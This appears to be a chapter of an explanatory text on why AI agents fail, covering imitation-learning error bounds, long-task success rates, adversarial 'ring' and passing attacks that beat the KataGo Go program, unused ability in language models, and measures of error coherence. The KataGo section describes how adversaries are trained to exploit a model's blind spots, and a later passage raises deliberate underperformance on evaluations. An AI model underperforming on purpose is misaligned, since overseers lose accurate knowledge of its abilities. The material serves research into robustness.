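After enough rounds, DAgger is guaranteed to produce at least one policy whose total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTe, plus a constant. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound comes from starting with the expert performing the whole task, then giving the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each additional step raises the total cost only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, which happens with probability e on average, and then by at most u. Over T steps, the increase is at most uTe.

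If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, then u = 2, and the main term for e = 0.01 and T = 100 is 2 instead of 100. So DAgger reduces the cost to order eT when mistakes are easy to undo. If a single slip sends the car over a cliff, the expert can't recover either, so u is about T and the bound goes back to eT².

The symbol e also means different things in the two bounds. For plain imitation it is the error rate in the expert's states, and for DAgger it is the error rate in the states the successive learners reach. The learners' states are more varied, so the same network may make more errors in them. If e rose to 0.03, the main term in the example would be 6, still far below 100. DAgger outperformed earlier methods when Ross and colleagues tested it on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros.

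### Imitating movements that are never exactly right

These bounds count each action as right or wrong. That works for a game with a few buttons, but a learned continuous action, such as a steering angle, will nearly always differ slightly from the expert's. A robot could therefore be counted wrong at every step even if it drove very well.

Tiny deviations can grow into large errors. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that on some tasks the error of any "simple" imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, relative to its error on the expert's own states. Roughly, an imitator is simple if its action changes smoothly with the state and any randomness in the action is the same in every state. If a deviation grew by 10 percent per step, for example, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after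 100 steps.

This happens even when the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system they came from. Each expert's actions keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. With any simple policy, the learner's small errors will compound in at least one of the two systems.

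A simulation of a system built for the proof shows the effect. A policy trained by ordinary imitation drifted far off course. A diffusion policy, which generates actions with the kind of model used to make images, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Yet all the learned policies eventually did worse than random inputs or no input at all. The errors in those two cases were larger at first but did not accumulate.

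The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every robot trained by imitation will fail like this. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Diffusion policies and policies that commit to several actions at once, both already common in robotics, fall outside the class of simple policies. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

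Errors compound more slowly when actions are discrete. The total error then grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, as in eT², and Simchowitz and colleagues cite work by Foster and others (2024) in which a suitable training loss can remove the dependence on length. This matters for language models, whose actions are discrete tokens.

### Success over many steps

A common estimate of a language-model agent's reliability treats each step as an independent trial. If the agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, it completes a T-step task with probability p^T. Over 100 steps, p = 0.99 gives a 37 percent chance of success, and p = 0.999 gives 90 percent.

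Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the task length at which the success rate falls to one half:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. An improvement that looks negligible in a single-step test can therefore let the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never corrects one. To test these assumptions, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning,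 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could be because long texts are harder to process, or because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that had a chosen share of errors. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models did almost perfectly when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too got worse when those answers contained mistakes.

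This effect, which the paper calls self-conditioning, makes errors cluster. It may arise because language models first train to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Mistakes also make further mistakes more likely for the imitation-trained driver that drifts onto the verge, but that driver never learned to steer back. The language model can still add, and it does so more accurately once somebody corrects its earlier mistakes.

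Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show it. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained this way were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 percent success, or about one error in 10,000 steps if its errors were independent.

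But even with reasoning, a model's accuracy on a step can depend on the task's length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, chains of calculations with reasoning enabled. At each step, the model multiplied the last result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Each chain came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Under the standard formula, the extra steps should not affect the first 24. In the first experiment, the model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

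Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, error rates fell back to the level of the short version. This suggests that splitting a long task can help, provided somebody can check the result in between. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points on its first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. These were artificial sums, so the size of the effect in ordinary agent work is unknown.

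Agents that correct their mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. If an agent goes wrong on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1 percent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. A coding agent can often catch and fix its errors by running tests, but an agent that has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person can't undo the mistake.

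### Whether the risk changes during a task

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has collected much of the evidence on longer tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as that time increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

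In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human, as radioactive atoms decay. If so, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. Ord dropped this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. For every model, Hamilton's curve implied that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

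However, the same curve can arise when the risk never declines within any task. If half the tasks have a success rate of 0.999 per step and the other half 0.95, overall success is 51 percent over 50 steps and 46 percent over 100. With the same constant risk for every task, 51 percent over 50 steps would become about 26 percent over 100. The risk appears to fall because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by step 50, so most of the tasks still running are easy ones. Zhao proves more generally that a mixture of tasks with constant risks can produce exactly the kind of curve METR fits if the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

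Running the same task several times helps because it shows how much tasks differ from each other. When Zhao reanalysed METR's data in this way, no analysis gave clear evidence that the risk declines, and many suggested that it rises for the most capable models. But these results can be interpreted as changes within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, which was not true of the chains of calculations.

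Averages over different agents or tasks can mislead too. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) starts from a mean success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42 percent success over eight steps, although 0.61⁸ is about 2 percent. Averaging over very different agents or tasks could explain the gap, but then neither figure is a good guide to a particular agent.

Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The newest agents are also hard to assess because METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those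 capabilities as getting harder to measure. Although the formula p^T explains well why long tasks are demanding, it is a poor forecast for any agent whose errors nobody has measured on tasks of that length.

### An opponent that searches for weak spots

The difficult situations described so far arose by accident, but an opponent can also look for them deliberately. The best-studied case is the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

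In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. They estimate that the network played about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and much better than the best humans when it searched with 4,096 visits per move.

Their adversary began as a network with random parameters. It trained only on its own moves, in games against a copy of KataGo that did not learn. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker can do this by running KataGo, without seeing its parameters. The untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so it started against weak versions from early in KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough, and later increased the amount of search that KataGo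 used.

#### A dispute about passing

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stray stones in the large area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too. Two passes in a row end a game of Go. Under the rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so it lost.

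Human players would normally have agreed that the stray stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the win. So one could argue that the adversary exploited a scoring convention and that KataGo played well.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Those rules were at least as common in its training as any other set, and the network receives the rules as an input. The options that make KataGo pass more like a human were switched off. KataGo could have captured the stray stones before passing.

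This reply is convincing for the match as they set it up. The rules were part of the task, so passing was a mistake and the loss shows a lack of skill. The lack was narrow, since KataGo correctly identified which areas it controlled and failed only to adjust its passing to the scoring. But if somebody had trained KataGo under these rules to play people under human ones, capturing stones that both players consider dead would be a waste of time. The fault would then lie in the choice of rules, as it lay in the choice of reward for the boat in CoastRunners.

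The researchers fixed the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had any move outside territory that was completely safe. The patched program won all 1,000 of its games against the first adversary. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves next loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, but the patched KataGo had to move.

#### The ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14 percent of the computation of KataGo's training. This one did not need the passing trick:

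| KataGo's visits per move | Patched against early passing? | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The 72 percent figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 57 and 84 percent.

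The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it. This is a competence failure rather than the pursuit of another goal, because KataGo still selects the moves it rates most likely to win, but its ratings are wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer, so the fault may lie in a small part of the network.

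The adversary beats KataGo even though it plays Go badly. It loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo.

People can also learn the trick. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players have used the trick against several other leading Go programs. The weakness therefore extends beyond one network and does not depend on a memorised sequence of moves.

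#### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers had it start some of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined later KataGo networks with more of the same training. They also ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. Finally, they trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type was to blame. Ring attacks beat the transformer too. The other two defences had these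 results:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by an adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |

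In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently on the assumption that it can then recapture one. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had been as good as dead survives.

The defences helped somewhat. The program that went through nine rounds usually beat all the earlier adversaries in the series when it had at least 16 visits, and new attacks on it worked less well when it searched more. But training an effective new attack still took much less computation than training the defence, and the outside adversary needed less than 5 percent of the computation used for the defended program. The newest network tested was from May 2024, so these results don't show how well later versions of KataGo resist attack.

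Training on rings resembles DAgger, since both train the policy on situations in which it failed. DAgger's guarantee covers the states a policy reaches in a given environment, but an opponent that keeps learning changes those states, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The various rings are almost the same to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because an opponent with the same blind spot would rarely exploit it.

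### What "superhuman" means

A player's strength is normally an average. If D(o) is how often the player meets opponent o, then

average-case strength = Σ D(o) · P(win against o), summed over opponents

worst-case strength = the lowest P(win against o) for any opponent o

When people call KataGo superhuman, they mean its average performance against ordinary opponents. They are right by that measure, and the adversary barely changes the average because opponents like it are rare.

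The worst-case measure doesn't give a fair comparison with people either, because an amateur loses to any professional and so also has a worst case close to zero. KataGo's failure is strange because it loses to a player whom amateurs beat. Tseng and colleagues have a more useful standard, which they call human robustness. A program meets it if nobody can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. None of the programs they tested met it.

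Human players have not faced the same test. Nobody has trained an opponent for thousands of processor-days against a frozen copy of a professional's mind, and such an opponent might well find some bizarre weakness. That is a good reason to be cautious about concluding that humans are robust in general. But the ring is still a failure of competence, since even novices can learn to handle it. A professional who lost to it once would also probably watch for it in the next game, whereas a network with fixed parameters can keep losing in the same way.

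The right measure depends on how the system is used. Someone who wants help analysing ordinary games can rely on KataGo's average strength. If opponents can practise against a copy and choose when to attack, as they might with an automated trading system, average strength is a poor guide to how the system will do. KataGo has the general ability to play Go but lacks the specific ability to judge certain large rings. Whether that makes it incompetent depends on whether the task includes opponents who know about the rings.

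## Having an ability and not using it

An agent can also fail at a task even when it can do every part of it. A language model that is given a noisy ruler and asked for the height of a toy block will often measure several times and take the average. If the same model is asked to build the tallest tower from a set of such blocks, it may measure each block once and start stacking. The model can measure carefully and appears to be trying to build the tower, so neither a missing skill nor a wrong goal obviously explains the failure.

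### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a given goal. They measure it as a ratio:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_achievable − R_random)

All three terms are expected returns. R_actual is the agent's return on the whole task. R_random is the return of a policy that picks actions at random and so uses no ability. R_achievable is the highest return that any policy with the agent's measured abilities could get. A value of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse.

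Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high, and the return is the height of a two-block tower. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so a random policy averages 16. Three invented agents might then score as follows:

| Agent | R_random | R_achievable | R_actual | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures badly but does its best | 16 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 1 |
| Measures well but often doesn't bother | 16 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 0.67 |
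| Beats the prediction from its abilities | 16 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 1.4 |

Goal-directedness differs from performance. The agent that often doesn't try builds taller towers than the one that measures inaccurately, even though it uses less of its ability.

The true value can't be 1.4, because R_achievable is the maximum over every policy with the agent's abilities, and the agent can't beat that on average. Unless it was lucky, the ability test must have underestimated the agent's abilities. But an underestimate won't always push the value above 1. If the agent that often doesn't bother had also been careless in the ability test, its R_achievable might have come out at 17.5, and its score would have risen from 0.67 to a plausible-looking 0.8.

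### The block-tower experiments

The blocks in the experiments were between 5 and 10 cm high. Each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The models were told in their instructions that readings could be noisy and that they could take as many as they liked. Repeated measurement is worthwhile because it reduces the chance that a 9 cm block will look taller than a 10 cm block from about 23 percent with one reading of each to about 1 percent with the average of ten readings of each.

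To predict what a model could achieve in the two-block tower task, Everitt and colleagues first tested its measuring separately:

1. They asked the model to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors over many runs.
2. They took a set of blocks from the tower task and added to each true height an error drawn at random from that record.
3. They picked the two blocks that now looked tallest and noted their true combined height.
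4. They repeated this 10,000 times. The average is R_achievable.

In a second task, the researchers gave the model the heights and asked for two towers as equal as possible. This requires thinking of possible arrangements, working out their heights and selecting the best, and they tested each ability separately. A third task also required the model to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined everything, including the measuring.

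Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out models trained to reason at length, which often made up the environment's replies. All eight models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

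Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about each model.

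Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, so they must have been too high. It then built a poor pair of towers.

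But taking fewer measurements can be reasonable. In a run of the two-block task, the same model measured four blocks once each, then remeasured only the two that looked tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. Someone who needs only the two tallest blocks has no reason to measure a short one carefully. Most models built worse towers than their measuring skill allowed, and this is therefore better evidence of unused ability.

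Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better two-block towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below what its abilities allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in five models of about the same age, on tasks from coding to creative writing. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reliably lowered the quality of its work, as graded by another language model. Incentives such as a promised $1,000 reward helped only some models. Because the discouraging sentence doesn't change a model's parameters, the drop in quality is a clear case of a model not using an ability it has.

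### Whether the parts add up to the whole

Everitt and colleagues' prediction rests on several assumptions, most of which they discuss. The simulation treats errors on different blocks as independent. If a model tended to overestimate every block in a run by one centimetre, its height estimates would be poor but it would still rank the blocks correctly. The simulation would then underestimate what the model could achieve. A model might also detect a mistake in one part of the task while working on another, or put more effort into the large task than into the small ones. All three effects would make its goal-directedness look too high.

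Difficulty in combining the parts would have the opposite effect. Judging by their logs, the models nearly always had the right plan, although in three of the tasks the researchers had to hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. But a model can know which steps to take and still be unable to keep track of them all at once.

More recent evidence suggests that this effect can be large. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied fast models that pick an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. They generated 1,200 situations, each with a log of events and an ordered list of four rules. The model had to apply the first rule whose condition held. JEV, a commercial model of this kind, read the relevant facts from the log almost perfectly, and it chose the right action every time when it was given the facts without the log.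 When it had to both read the log and choose the action, it was right 79 percent of the time. In most of its errors, it skipped an earlier rule that applied or acted on a true but irrelevant fact.

JEV scored about 20 points below the nearly perfect score that Everitt's method would predict. JEV's inability to reliably gather scattered facts and apply an ordered rule in a single pass explains this shortfall better than a lack of goal-directedness, to which Everitt's method would attribute it. When Li, Krishnan and Padman added JEV's own answers about the facts to its input, it chose correctly 97 percent of the time.

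Not every model shows this drop. Gemma-4-31B, which also answered without reasoning, was right 99 percent of the time from the log alone. OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons first, scored 93 percent, and most of its errors came from misreading the facts. Combining tasks can also lower performance when they have little to do with each other. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models followed formatting instructions 2 to 21 percent less often when they also had to solve a problem, and in one case the formatting instructions cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93 to 27 percent.

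Long contexts may also contribute to the failures, since a model in the middle of a large task has more text to process than one measuring a single block. To test this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they did the task by themselves, so length can't be the whole explanation. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did badly in long conversations with four or more blocks. The test doesn't show whether combining subtasks hurts performance, though, because the researchers decided what the model should do next.

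### Stating one action and choosing another

In some experiments a model works out the right action and then does something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a game in which a player presses buttons that pay different average rewards and tries to maximize the total. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method gives each button a score:

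score = average reward so far + c·√(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and c sets how much the player explores. The second term is large for buttons the player has rarely tried and infinite for buttons never tried.

Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, write out this method, compute the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button 87 percent of the time. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When made to try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. It could evidently choose well between buttons it had information about, but it didn't gather that information on its own. Reinforcement learning on the game made smaller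 versions of the model explore more, especially with an added reward for pressing untried buttons.

Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, but they also use the term for other failures. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Plaat and colleagues apply it to a model that can describe the right algorithm but can't carry it out, and note that an external program can run the algorithm instead. That is an ordinary lack of skill, since describing a method and executing it are different abilities. Gemma2's failure is harder to explain as a lack of skill because the model had already finished the calculation and only had to press the button it had named.

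The gap persists in some newer models. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool, then made the tool return paragraphs about unrelated subjects. When asked, the agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless at least 97 percent of the time, but most of them kept searching until they had used all eight of their actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions without intervention, but got 114 right when the software forced an answer after five useless results in a row.

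The agents might have had a good reason to continue, since the original prompt mentioned neither the limit on actions nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the prompt included both, small models did answer, but mostly on their last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, those models made about twice as many searches and did no better. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question once the prompt also set a penalty for each search, but did so whether or not the search results were useful. So it had been able to answer all along, but it still lacked a way to base the decision to stop on its own judgments. Claude Sonnet 5 did this to some extent without help, but still used up all its actions on 45 percent of the questions where the forced stop would have applied.

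A model's answers about a task are not always a better guide to its knowledge than its actions. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required and separately recorded which tools they used. On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly answered that none were needed 94 percent of the time but used none only 59 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, giving the correct answer on 27 percent of these tasks and using no tools on 52 percent.

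An agent may also diagnose a problem correctly and still leave most of it unsolved. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, from noisy signs. Each model named 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually within a week. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, where a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs scores 0 and a policy that has the same information as the models and updates its beliefs by exact calculation scores 1.

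The scale resembles Everitt's, but its upper end is what a near-ideal manager would achieve, and these models may not have the skill to match that. A model can know that a port is congested without knowing how many units to order, or whether to pay $15 a unit for air freight to avoid losing $20 on each missed sale. Some of the models seem to have lost money by paying too much for protection, which looks more like poor judgment about costs than an unused ability.

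In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate wrong beliefs from failures to act on right ones. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. They also estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given its own beliefs and preferences. This loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned first. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the researchers inferred the preferences from the model's moves, and the inferred preferences predicted only 45 percent of its new moves when it reasoned first.

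### Where unused ability belongs

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an unused ability counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent's behaviour fits some other goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest one possible goal, brevity, because developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once could be giving up tower height for brevity, which would be a mild case of pursuing the wrong goal. One could test this by letting the model request ten readings with one short command. A model that was saving effort should use the command, while one that failed to infer that it needed more readings would probably still take only one. The clearest case of a rival goal is deliberate underperformance, in which a system fails an evaluation because failing serves some other aim. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness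 in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility.

Brevity can't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 used all its actions on a broken search tool and then gave no answer. This looks more like a higher-level competence failure, in managing abilities rather than having them. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) similarly treats holding on to a goal and checking one's work as capabilities of agents in general, which can fail like any others. On this view, it is a competence failure when an agent loses sight of its main goal because of a local obstacle, or skips a check.

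Failing to use an ability doesn't always show that the agent lacked a further ability to use it. If it did, no agent could have an unused ability, and a person who didn't bother to check their work would count as unable to. A reasonable test is whether the agent uses the ability when given a good reason to. If it still doesn't, and no other goal explains why, the failure is one of competence. If a sentence of encouragement is enough, the agent already had the competence and only lacked the tendency to use it, so the case is neither a competence failure nor pursuit of the wrong objective. Encouragement recovered part of Gemini 2.0 Flash's shortfall but left most of it in place, so that model falls somewhere between the two cases.

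## Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Running the same task again is an easy way to learn more about a failure. A language model's answers depend partly on chance, so it may repeat its mistake, make a different one or succeed. In early 2026, Hägele and colleagues based a measure on this variation. They interpret repeated errors as a sign that a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and varying errors as a sign that it is a "hot mess", whose actions don't further any goal. The phrase comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team, who conjectured in 2023 that more intelligent systems behave less coherently.

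### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians split the error of a predictor into two parts. Bias is the error of its average prediction, and variance is the scatter of its predictions around that average:

error = bias² + variance

The average usually runs over many models, each trained separately. Hägele and colleagues instead take a single trained model and average over its repeated answers to the same question. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

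error-incoherence = (variance summed over all questions) / (error summed over all questions)

A value of 0 means every error repeats exactly, and a value of 1 means the model's average answer is right and all its error is scatter.

A small example shows how the measure behaves. Suppose a question has two options. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and score each answer by its squared distance from the right one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. For a model that is wrong with probability p:

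1. The expected error is 2p.
2. The average answer is (1 − p, p). Its squared distance from (1, 0) is p² + p², so the bias term is 2p².
3. The variance is what remains, 2p − 2p² = 2p(1 − p).
4. Error-incoherence is 2p(1 − p) / 2p = 1 − p.

On a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent, error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the variance of the model's answers falls from 0.48 to 0.18.

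Over several such questions, error-incoherence is 1 − Σp²/Σp. If one of the model's errors is picked at random and that question is asked again, this is the chance that the new answer is right. With the same 80 percent accuracy on ten questions, a model that is wrong a fifth of the time on every question scores 0.8, while one that always fails the same two questions scores 0.

Comparing models of different accuracy is riskier. If a larger model has half the error rate of a smaller one on every question, its error-incoherence is higher, whether or not their goals differ.

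For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues scored errors logarithmically instead of by squared distance. They report similar trends with both methods, but the logarithmic one can distort the comparison further. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the team's code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question:

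| How the nine answers fell | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |
| Three on each option | 0.940 |
| Four right, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 0.997 |
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |

When the most common answer is the right one, this version counts nearly all the error as variance, so a model that is right eight times in nine gets the maximum score, higher than a model that chooses uniformly at random. The problem is worst when each answer is a single letter, as in the comparisons of model size. For most of the other multiple-choice tests, the team asked models to give a probability for each option.

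### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. The tasks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, agents tried to fix faults in real software, and the error was the share of a task's automatic tests that the fix failed. The models also answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, collecting three answers with each of ten sets.

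Hägele and colleagues report that errors vary more when models reason or act for longer, which they call their most robust finding. They sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and error-incoherence was higher on the questions with longer reasoning.

Models did worse on the questions they reasoned about for longer. If they had failed more often on every question, the score of 1 − p would have fallen instead of rising, so the mix of errors must have changed. For example, a model might always fail one easy question in ten, which gives a score of 0, but fail each hard question half the time, which gives 0.5.

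On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data using four other measures: how widely a model's answers were spread, how often two answers to a question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's most common one, and how often a model failed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families. This is consistent with the original numbers, because bias and variance can both fall while bias falls faster. But the larger models gave steadier answers, which is nearly the opposite of what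 "more incoherent" suggests.

The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network received its current position as a string of digits and output the next step. It did this 2,048 times in a row, so its errors could accumulate. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

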